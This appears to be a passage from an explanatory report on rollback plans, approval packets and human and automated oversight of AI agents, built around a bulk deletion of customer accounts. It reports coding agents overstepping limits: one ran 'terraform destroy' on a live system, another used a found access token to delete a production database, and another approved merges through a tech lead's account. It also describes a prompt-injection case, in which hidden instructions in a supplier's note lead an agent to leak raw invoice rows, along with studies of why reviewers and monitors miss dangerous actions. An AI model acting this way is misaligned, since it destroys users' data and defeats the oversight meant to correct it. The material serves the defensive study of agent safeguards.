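Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, but had left its state file, the record of what exists, on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the live system and began creating duplicates. Grigorev cancelled the run, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied an archive over from the old computer. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live system. The agent then said that running `terraform destroy`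 would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually, and ran it. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He says his mistakes included relying on backups without fully testing how to restore them. He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and a nightly job restores the latest one and checks that the database answers a simple query.

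A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. A coding agent working on an unrelated task found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The command also made the backups look unavailable.

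OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. However, Tom's Hardware and Railway both report that PocketOS recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through that interface, and also delays the deletion of backups.

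In both cases, a single command affected the data and the backups. A company should therefore keep at least one backup that the login used for the change can't delete.

### Four ways back

| Way back | What it requires | What may remain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot | A complete copy from before the change, out of the change's reach | Everything written since the copy |
| Running the inverse operation | An exact opposite of the change, and a record of any old values it needs | Whatever people or programs did because of the change |
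| Compensation | A new action that offsets the effect, and the authority to take it | The original effect, along with any fees and delays |
| Repairing forwards | A known fault that somebody can fix | Any harm done before the fix |

Restoring a snapshot works even if nobody understands what went wrong. But if the company deleted the accounts on Monday and restored the whole database on Thursday, it would lose three days of orders. It could restore only the affected rows, but somebody would have to reconcile them with the changes made since Monday.

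An inverse operation reverses one change and leaves later, unrelated work alone. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, builds an agent that adds documents to a knowledge base after a person approves each one. The developer writes a `revert` function alongside the tool for saving documents, so the inverse exists before the agent asks for approval. If a document turns out to be wrong, a separate rollback command runs `revert`, which deletes the document by the ID it received on upload. Deleting the document doesn't correct any answers the agent has already based on it.

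Compensation is for effects that nobody can reverse exactly. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but it doesn't cover an overdraft fee she may have paid in the meantime.

Repairing forwards means leaving the change in place and fixing what is wrong with it. If an agent has published a password, for example, someone has to replace the password, because people who saw it could still use it after the page is taken down.

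### Sagas

Database researchers use "compensation" more broadly, for any later transaction that cancels an earlier one, including an exact inverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed the idea for transactions that last hours or days. Locks held for that long can hold up everyone else. A saga divides the work into smaller transactions that take effect one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating transaction. (The last one may not need a partner, since the saga is complete when it succeeds.)

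If T1 to Tn are the steps and C1, C2 and so on are their compensations, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth booking fails. The system cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first. For each cancellation, it has to subtract one from the flight's current number of reserved seats rather than restore the old number, because other people may have booked or cancelled since.

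Even a correct cancellation can leave some effects in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One customer takes the remaining five, and the system turns away another who wants three. When the first customer cancels, the number of reserved seats returns to 95, but the second customer still has no seats. If nobody had used the changed number in the meantime, cancelling would have fully undone the reservation. The paper also notes that some actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile, can't be reversed or compensated for in this way.

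Sagas need preparation, because after a crash the system can't run a compensating step whose code it has lost. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that the first transaction should store the code for all the later ones. They also consider what happens if a compensating step itself fails, for instance because a file is missing. Running it again would probably produce the same error, leaving the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. The system can then try a differently written version of the step, or a programmer can repair the step by hand. They admit that manual repair is inelegant, but consider it practical.

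Some sagas can instead continue after a crash by returning to the last save-point and running the missing steps. This suits jobs that will eventually succeed, such as calculating interest on every account at a bank. It wouldn't help with the customer database if the list were wrong, because the system would finish deleting the wrong accounts.

An agent's request for approval should also cover the compensating steps. A refund is a payment too, so if the approver has authorised only the original charge, a refund needed at three in the morning may have to wait until she wakes up.

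### Planarian

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records what it needs to undo an agent's actions while the agent works. The agent's local tools run in a sandbox, and Planarian takes snapshots of the sandbox's files and running programs between tool calls. Planarian often can't take a snapshot of an outside service, so a proxy between the agent and the service records how to reverse each change. During a rollback, the proxy undoes these changes from newest to oldest, as in a saga, and Planarian restores the sandbox to the matching snapshot.

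When the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the affected rows, runs the agent's statement and records which rows it touched, all in a single transaction. The proxy can then restore the old values and delete any new rows. If it can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request without running it. A company could instead send such requests to a human for approval. Cordon avoids many reversals by holding changes back, but it can't undo a message after releasing it.

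Guo and colleagues measured how much longer tasks took with Planarian than with no snapshots. In two of the tests, they also compared Planarian with a system that takes a full snapshot each time.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

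Much of the saving comes from recording only what has changed since the last snapshot. Planarian can also take snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response. The low overhead removes one reason for not preparing a rollback. However, these figures come from replaying recorded tool calls, so they don't show whether a person or an agent would notice a mistake in time and choose the right point to return to.

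In a separate experiment, agents playing games could use rollback after losing to return to an earlier point and try something else. Within 100 steps, an agent with rollback scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without Planarian, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft. Some of the gain may have come from changes in the games' timing, because taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the scores. Games are also an easy case, since nobody outside the game relies on the moves the agent takes back.

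Planarian has only a prototype proxy for SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent works with. That assumption would fail for the customer database. If Planarian restored an old version of a customer's record, it could overwrite an address the customer had updated since, which would be the same mistake as restoring an old seat count.

Restoring the agent doesn't necessarily correct its reasoning. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also make it repeat one-off actions such as payments, or reuse an approval, so the harness should log these actions and used approvals outside the state it restores.

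### Rehearsing the restore

The agent's revised deletion script already copies the 109,000 invoices to an archive. To make the whole deletion reversible, the agent adds an export of the 39,300 accounts and of the 640 "referred by" values that the deletion would blank.

Making this backup is a write, and on the live system it would create another file of customers' names and addresses. The data owner has permitted only masked copies for testing, so the agent includes the live export in its request, along with where the file would go, who could open it and when the database team would delete it. If the company wants to delete the accounts to hold less personal data, it would still hold that data for as long as it kept the export.

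On Sunday, the agent rehearses the deletion and the restore on the isolated server. This time, the database team also starts a copy of the customer website there, with a stand-in for the mail service, so the agent can check whether customers could log in to restored accounts. The agent runs the deletion, restores the accounts, and then restores their invoices and the missing "referred by" values. The restore takes 14 minutes. The comparison program finds no differences from the original data, and test logins to several restored accounts work.

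However, the stand-in mail service has caught 39,300 emails telling customers that their accounts are closed. The website sends one whenever the database notifies it of a deletion. Saturday's tests missed this because the website wasn't running.

On the live system, the restore would bring back the accounts but couldn't recall the emails. The company could send a correction, but some customers would probably mistake one of the two messages for a scam. The agent therefore changes the plan so that the website team switches the closing emails off before the deletion and back on afterwards. It repeats the rehearsal with the emails off, and the stand-in receives none.

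Switching off the emails also needs approval, because anyone who closes their own account while they are off won't get a confirmation. The data owner may decide that the company should warn inactive customers before deleting their accounts. Somebody would then have to write that message and allow time for replies.

### What the plan contains

After the rehearsal, the agent can put the plan in a form that a tired engineer could follow:

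| Item | Entry for the customer accounts |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A deleted customer proves to be active: restore that account. The number of deleted accounts or invoices differs from the approved diff: restore everything. |
| Steps | Restore accounts from the export and invoices from the archive, fill in "referred by" fields that are still blank, then run the comparison program |
| Who may run it | The database engineer on call, without further approval |
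| Time needed | 14 minutes in the rehearsal, probably longer on the live database |
| Time limit | 30 days, after which the database team deletes the export |
| Data written since the change | Keep all new orders and edits; list customers who have registered again so that a person can merge their accounts |
| Effects that cannot be recalled | Any contacts the mailing-list supplier removes and any fees it charges; any lost sales while a customer is locked out |

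The rollback trigger should be something the engineer can observe. A trigger like "if anything goes wrong" would leave her to decide under pressure whether a single complaint justifies restoring 39,300 accounts.

An outage can also last longer than the 14 minutes the rollback takes, because someone first has to notice the problem and reach the engineer. A customer may have been locked out for days by then.

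### What a rehearsal is worth

A simple formula estimates the value of a reliable rollback:

Expected loss = p × (q × R + (1 − q) × D)

Here p is the chance that the change is wrong, and q is the chance that the rollback works if the change is wrong. R is the cost of a successful recovery, and D is the permanent loss if recovery fails.

As an invented example, suppose p is 2 per cent, R is $2,000 and D is $400,000. If an untested rollback has a 50 per cent chance of working, the expected loss is 0.02 × ($1,000 + $200,000), or $4,020. If rehearsing it and fixing the faults raises that chance to 95 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.02 × ($1,900 + $20,000), or $438. The rehearsal is therefore worth doing if it costs less than the $3,582 difference. For a test account whose permanent loss would cost $50, even a perfect rollback would save at most $1 on average.

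The hardest number to estimate is q, because the mistake that makes a change wrong can also ruin the rollback. Grigorev's nightly backups might have worked after a disk failure, but `terraform destroy` removed them along with the database. The company should estimate q for the particular change, not from how often its backups work in general.

### Whether a way back makes approval too easy

A reviewer who believes she can undo a change may check it less carefully. Grigorev admitted that he relied too heavily on his backups, which suggests this worry is realistic.

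By this formula, with a tested rollback that works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of approving a wrong change would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent before the company was worse off than with the untested one. But if the plan only looks reliable and still works half the time, any extra carelessness adds to the loss. Doubling the chance of a wrong change to 4 per cent would double the expected loss to $8,040.

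The objection is therefore much stronger against untested plans. The agent should say next to the plan whether anyone has rehearsed it, and list the effects that can't be undone at the top of the request. It also shouldn't call the deletion "reversible" without mentioning the 30-day limit.

The data owner can guard against overconfidence by asking whether she would still delete an account if nobody could restore it. For the 85 accounts with a last-used date of 1970, the answer is probably no. The company could restore them within 30 days, but any active customers among them would be locked out, so it's better to leave these accounts off the list until someone has checked them.

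## What the human reviewer sees, and what review catches

The dry-run, the diff and the rollback plan help at the approval step only if the data owner notices problems in them. Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that people examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

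The two rates don't prove that people review plans more carefully, though they may well do so. Most single commands are routine, so a user who read every one closely might still approve 97 per cent. A plan gives the user far more to disagree with. A programmer might reject one because it uses a library she dislikes or does the work in an awkward order, though neither is dangerous. To find out whether review catches dangerous proposals, researchers have to plant some and count how many the reviewers reject.

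### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

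Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

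Anthropic published the study in support of a change to its own product, and the comparison is less clear-cut than it looks. A lost file would have cost the testers nothing, because the projects weren't theirs. Developers at work may be more careful. The catch rate also leaves out how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands in those sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100 per cent. (Needless blocks were rare in Anthropic's earlier test on real calls.)

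The bigger limitation for the customer database is that the testers saw single commands, without a diff, a rollback plan or a statement of what the command would lead to. The study is strong evidence that a long stream of bare prompts is a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show how well the data owner would make one decision with a weekend's worth of evidence.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people judge whole plans. Its 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.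 Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

Three of the six plans had flaws, but most people trusted them. Among the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent of each group trusted each flawed plan. The repair booking misled the most people. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. One transaction therefore never happened, and without edits the agent never completed the task correctly.

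Letting people edit the plans hardly helped. The currency plan's average quality rose from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the agent then succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. Participants also made the three correct plans worse, lowering their average from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suspect the plans were convincing because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice" and saw nothing to improve.

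Checking individual actions did help with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. When participants could intervene during execution, the share of correct results rose from about 5 per cent to just over 20 per cent. People had a better chance of spotting a wrong itinerary than a wrong plan.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind. The fault in the currency plan also broke a formatting rule that participants had learned in a short tutorial, so missing it is weak evidence about their general judgement. Still, the plan's text looked complete, and a single trial run would have shown one transaction where the user had asked for two. The researchers suggest simulating a plan first and letting people decide from the results whether to revise it, which is much like giving the reviewer a dry run.

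### Whether more evidence leads to better decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. It studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. For example, a user tells an agent to send the company's auditor summary totals only. The agent then follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

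Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
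| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The last display added no facts to the log, only a statement above the approval buttons that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This statement may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

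Preparation therefore seems to make approval better informed but slower, and to lead people to refuse a few legitimate requests. But each display had only 20 users, all unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Half the requests were unsafe, whereas a real reviewer might see one bad request in several hundred and stop expecting any. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The consequence statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with either of the last two displays.

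### Too much to review

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

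The company coped partly by having people review more, but mostly by moving review to software. The share of pull requests that received an automatic review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

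The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. This may be because much of the old reviewing had caught little, or because reverts are too crude a measure and miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out hidden problems. The result is also hard to apply to the customer accounts, because developers can usually revert a bad merge, but the company won't be able to restore a deleted customer after 30 days.

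In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. The paper also cites StrongDM, a firm whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Fatigue may not be the only reason, as The Decoder also mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements in the product.

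An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter. The data owner should get one request that covers the archive, the export and the deletion, rather than dozens of prompts over the weekend. But an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful.

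Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action and approved those seven 40 per cent of the time. For a second group, an automatic reviewer handled eight actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the request. This group approved the seven 46 per cent of the time, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter.

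A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went too far. Setting rules in advance thus settled few decisions and, for whatever reason, went with more lenient ones later. (Yan recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison a little less secure.)

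People paid attention to consequences. In the group that judged every action, 88 per cent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent allowed a public post about the trip. Approving the call wasn't necessarily a mistake, since users may authorise extra help with their own affairs. The data owner may likewise approve more than the employee asked for, as long as the request makes clear what is extra.

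### Deferring to the agent

A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a wrong answer because the agent seems competent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One participant asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and the order came to include garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser had only two new items.

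The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 employees of a large technology company. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots and text. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and each participant judged whether answers were correct, using the new display for some tasks and the ordinary record of steps for others.

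Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new display, which is no meaningful improvement. They found errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Twelve people are too few to measure this effect precisely, but it suggests that a well-designed packet could make the data owner more confident without making her right more often.

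Green tick marks may have contributed. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its reasoning to have met it, even if the claim was false. A packet should use ticks only for things that software or a person has checked independently, and mark everything else as unchecked.

It may also help to have the reviewer do some work before seeing the agent's conclusion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting a machine's answer. For instance, the data owner could look up ten of the randomly chosen accounts before the harness shows her the agent's recommendation. This would take a few minutes, far too long for a routine command, which is another reason to keep gates rare.

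### Evidence that favours the proposal

An agent that writes the case for its own proposal also decides what to leave out. This can cause problems even when the agent isn't deceptive. The agent in the example spent a weekend working out how to delete accounts safely and may never have looked for reasons to keep them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks meant to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

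Software can produce much of the evidence instead. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a monitor records the calls the agent makes and traces which files were used to produce others, without reading the agent's description of its work. In a separate test with 120 requests that broke the rules and 120 that didn't, the monitor caught 107 violations, missed seven and raised five false alarms. It reported the other six violations as unknown, so that missing evidence wouldn't be mistaken for a clean result. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice an error in the monitor's summary, and the study of Magentic-UI gives some reason to doubt that they would.

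A monitor can't supply arguments, so the packet should also contain an argument against the proposal. The agent that did the work is a poor choice to write it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reviewer working in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the same session. A model from another company might help further, since it may not miss the same errors. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), a second agent from a different provider checked 20 pieces of development work and found something important in 8. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent.

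Xu and Chen's system also sometimes passed the second agent only part of the work and still recorded the review as a success. The harness should therefore confirm that the second agent received everything. These experiments didn't test whether a written case against an action changes people's decisions, but including one is an easy precaution and, for a bulk deletion, probably worth the extra page or so of reading.

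For the riskiest changes, a company can ask for a second reviewer, who should ideally decide before learning what the first one thought. The approvals also have to come from people. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* mentions a financial technology startup where the only approval for 71 of 263 merges was one that an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. Those merges appeared to meet the company's rule that someone other than the author must review each change.

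### Letting software approve instead

If people miss most dangerous commands, software could check commands instead. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier replaces the approval prompts, but the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps on these plans would get the same default.

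Anthropic bases its case on the study with paid testers and on real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode. Those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work, in which case the classifier is not responsible for the whole difference.

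Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its newest models with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts in auto mode succeeded. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without the classifier, so most of the protection must have come from the models themselves.

Automatic reviewers have trouble when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which they missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic's own engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

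Much of the dispute is therefore about whom to compare the classifier with, because it looks good next to a tired user on her sixtieth prompt but much less good next to an attentive expert. The *Singapore Consensus* says that oversight of individual actions is "already showing strain", and the evidence from Claude Code supports this. In Yan's experiment, too, the automatic reviewer referred every overreaching action to people, who then approved nearly half of them.

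This supports taking people off routine prompts, but it doesn't show that software should make the important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division, in which software blocks clear violations and people decide the cases it can't settle, after being told what evidence is missing. When their monitor could block actions, one agent broke the user's rules in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also finished four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

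In the customer database example, a classifier could check the hundreds of queries and test commands that the agent runs over the weekend. The data owner would still decide on the deletion of her customers' records, because a classifier, however accurate, has no authority to approve it.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. But awareness may not be enough. One participant who tested Magentic-UI's displays knew that people can stop paying attention when they use such systems.

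The article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. An agent that deletes inactive customer accounts probably falls outside it, though data protection law still applies to the records. The duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules, and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

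### A review packet for the customer accounts

On Sunday evening, the agent removes the 85 accounts with a last-used date of 1970 from the list because nobody has checked them yet. That leaves 39,215 accounts with 108,900 invoices. The agent repeats the deletion and the restore on the isolated copy with the new list, then asks the harness to assemble the packet.

The layout draws on design principles that Hossain and colleagues tested. It quotes the original request, names the exact action, states the combined consequences, and links each claim to its evidence. Anything that can't be undone appears near the top. The right-hand column shows the data owner where each entry came from, so she can see which ones depend on the agent's own claims. The harness hides the final row until she has looked up the sample accounts.

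| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve, change or refuse the deletion of 39,215 customer accounts from the live database | Harness |
| Original request | "Remove every account that nobody has used for 24 months" | Employee's message |
| Cannot be undone | Any contacts the mailing-list supplier removes and any fees it charges; the whole deletion after 30 days | Agent |
| Other consequences | 108,900 invoices move to an archive; 640 remaining accounts lose their "referred by" value | Comparison program |
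| Also included in this approval | Creating the archive; exporting the accounts, with names and addresses, for 30 days; switching off account-closing emails during the deletion | Agent |
| Left out | 1,900 accounts with an unpaid invoice; 85 without a reliable last-used date | Database query |
| Test | Full run on Sunday evening, on a masked copy of Friday's data | Harness log |
| Not tested | Changes since Friday, 23:00; the supplier's system; speed while customers are using the database | Agent |
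| Way back | Restore rehearsed with no differences from the original; 14 minutes on the copy, probably longer on the live database | Harness log |
| Please check | Look up 10 of the 100 randomly chosen accounts: do these customers seem inactive? | Comparison program |
| Case against | Nobody has warned these customers. About 14,600 of them used their accounts within the past three years, and some may simply buy rarely. The request gives no reason for choosing 24 months. | Second agent, in a fresh session |
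| Open questions | Does the supplier charge for each removed contact? Are the 12 accounts with more than 500 invoices former business customers? Does anyone use "referred by"? | Agent |
| Recommendation | Approve once the supplier has answered and someone has checked the 12 large accounts | Agent |

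## Waiting for the decision and carrying out only what was approved

Even after a careful review, the company can delete the wrong data if the database changes before the deletion runs, or if the company runs something other than what the data owner read. Both risks grow with the time between request and execution, and that time depends partly on when the agent asks for approval.

### When to ask

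Suppose a reviewer can look at a request 6 hours after she is notified. Preparation takes 2 hours, review 0.5 hours and execution 0.25 hours. If the agent notifies her at the start and prepares while she is busy, the job takes 6 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 6.75 hours. If it prepares first and then notifies her, the job takes 2 + 6 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 8.75 hours. Early notice saves the preparation time or the reviewer's delay, whichever is shorter.

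This assumes that the 6 hours start when she gets the notice, for instance because she works through requests in order. If she is in meetings until three o'clock, both approaches take 6.75 hours. The data owner's case is similar, since she is away until Monday and a notice on Friday evening saves no time over a packet on Sunday night. The earlier notice does let her refuse from her phone on Saturday, name a deputy, or tell the agent which evidence she wants.

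The agent should first run the quick checks that could show there is nothing to approve, then notify the approver before it starts the long ones. If the agent's first count had found no inactive accounts, or if a company rule had already forbidden the deletion, notifying her before those checks would have interrupted her for no reason.

An agent can also send a notice before it knows what it will propose. In the example, the number of accounts fell from 41,200 to 39,300 as the agent learned more. A busy reviewer might reply "fine, go ahead" to the first number. For a bulk deletion, the notice should let her refuse but not approve, because there is no fixed list yet for her to approve.

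### How an agent waits

The model doesn't have to run during the wait. The harness can save the job, stop, and start the model again when the decision arrives. Cloudflare's Workflows service, for example, stores the result of each completed step, so a run can pause for days and survive a restart without repeating those steps. A developer can make the run wait for a message that contains the decision. By default the wait ends with an error after 24 hours, so a request sent on Friday evening would lapse on Saturday, before the data owner had seen it. The developer can set a longer limit.

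The saved state should include the exact action the agent proposes and the version of the data it is based on. If the harness saves only the conversation, the model has to write the action again after the approval, and it may write something slightly different.

Meanwhile, the agent can continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer, such as a report on new customers that the employee also asked for. It shouldn't act as if the request had been approved, for example by telling the finance department that storage costs will fall. Preparation also needs an end point, because an agent can nearly always find one more thing to check. The harness can set one by listing the evidence to collect and imposing a spending limit and a deadline.

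The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec can set the latest time an agent may keep working. It stops harmless preparation as well as action, so a timer that runs out on Saturday would leave the packet unfinished. OpenAI also requires helper agents to respect stop-work requests. If the data owner refuses on Saturday, a helper that is still testing the restore has to stop.

If nobody answers, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal. *Right to History* (2026) describes a control program that can hold an agent's action until a person decides, and rejects the action if a time limit passes first. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code also deny any call that needs approval during an unattended run, if the developer hasn't set a permission mode or supplied a rule or program that approves the call. Gemini CLI, by contrast, approves its own exit from plan mode when no user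 is present.

Asking more people is another option. *xChk* (2026) describes an approval system that first notifies a preferred approver, by Slack or text message for example, and widens the group if she doesn't answer in time. This is sound only if everyone in the wider group has authority over the data, which an available colleague from another department may not have.

Treating silence as refusal can delay useful work. The delay does little harm with the customer accounts, which stay in the database a little longer. But if an agent notices that someone is using a stolen payment card, each hour of waiting may cost money. The company should therefore give the agent standing permission to block suspicious cards, and treat silence as refusal for everything else.

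### Tying an approval to one action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. According to the paper, such an approval protects people only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs.

Several common designs fail this test. Anyone who can write in the agent's chat can answer "reply yes to continue". A notification on the reviewer's phone is harder to fake, but if the agent writes the text, the reviewer approves a description that may not match the action. A one-time code doesn't record what the reviewer agreed to, so it could authorise a different call. An approval for a whole tool or session can authorise later actions the reviewer never saw.

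EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), addresses misleading descriptions. Its own software turns the request's structured content into the text that the approver sees, then signs that same content and checks the execution against it. The approval is tied to the approver, the current state of the task, the revision of the plan and an expiry time, among other things. If the target, a value or the state changes, the approval is void.

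The data owner reads her packet on Monday. A database engineer has checked older login records for the 85 accounts with a last-used date of 1970 and found them all inactive. The data owner puts them back on the list, which now has the same 39,300 accounts that the agent tested on Saturday. The old fingerprint no longer matches, so the harness issues a new packet. The supplier has confirmed that it doesn't charge for removed contacts, and the 12 large accounts belong to businesses that have closed. She accepts the argument that nobody has warned the customers, and asks the marketing team to write to them and give them two weeks to log in.

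Her approval could then contain these entries:

| Item | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Archive the invoices, export the accounts and delete them, using the reviewed script | Running an altered script |
| Targets | The 39,300 accounts in the file with the approved fingerprint | Adding or swapping accounts |
| Approver | The data owner, through her own login | Approval by the employee or the agent |
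| Time | Tuesday in two weeks, between 02:00 and 04:00 | Use of the approval months later |
| Uses | One | A second run |
| Permission | A login that can delete, issued to the execution program for those two hours | Use of the login for anything else |

The agent never receives the login. A small program checks the approval and the fingerprints, then runs the script. This program has to be trustworthy, but it is much easier to inspect than a language model because it does only one thing.

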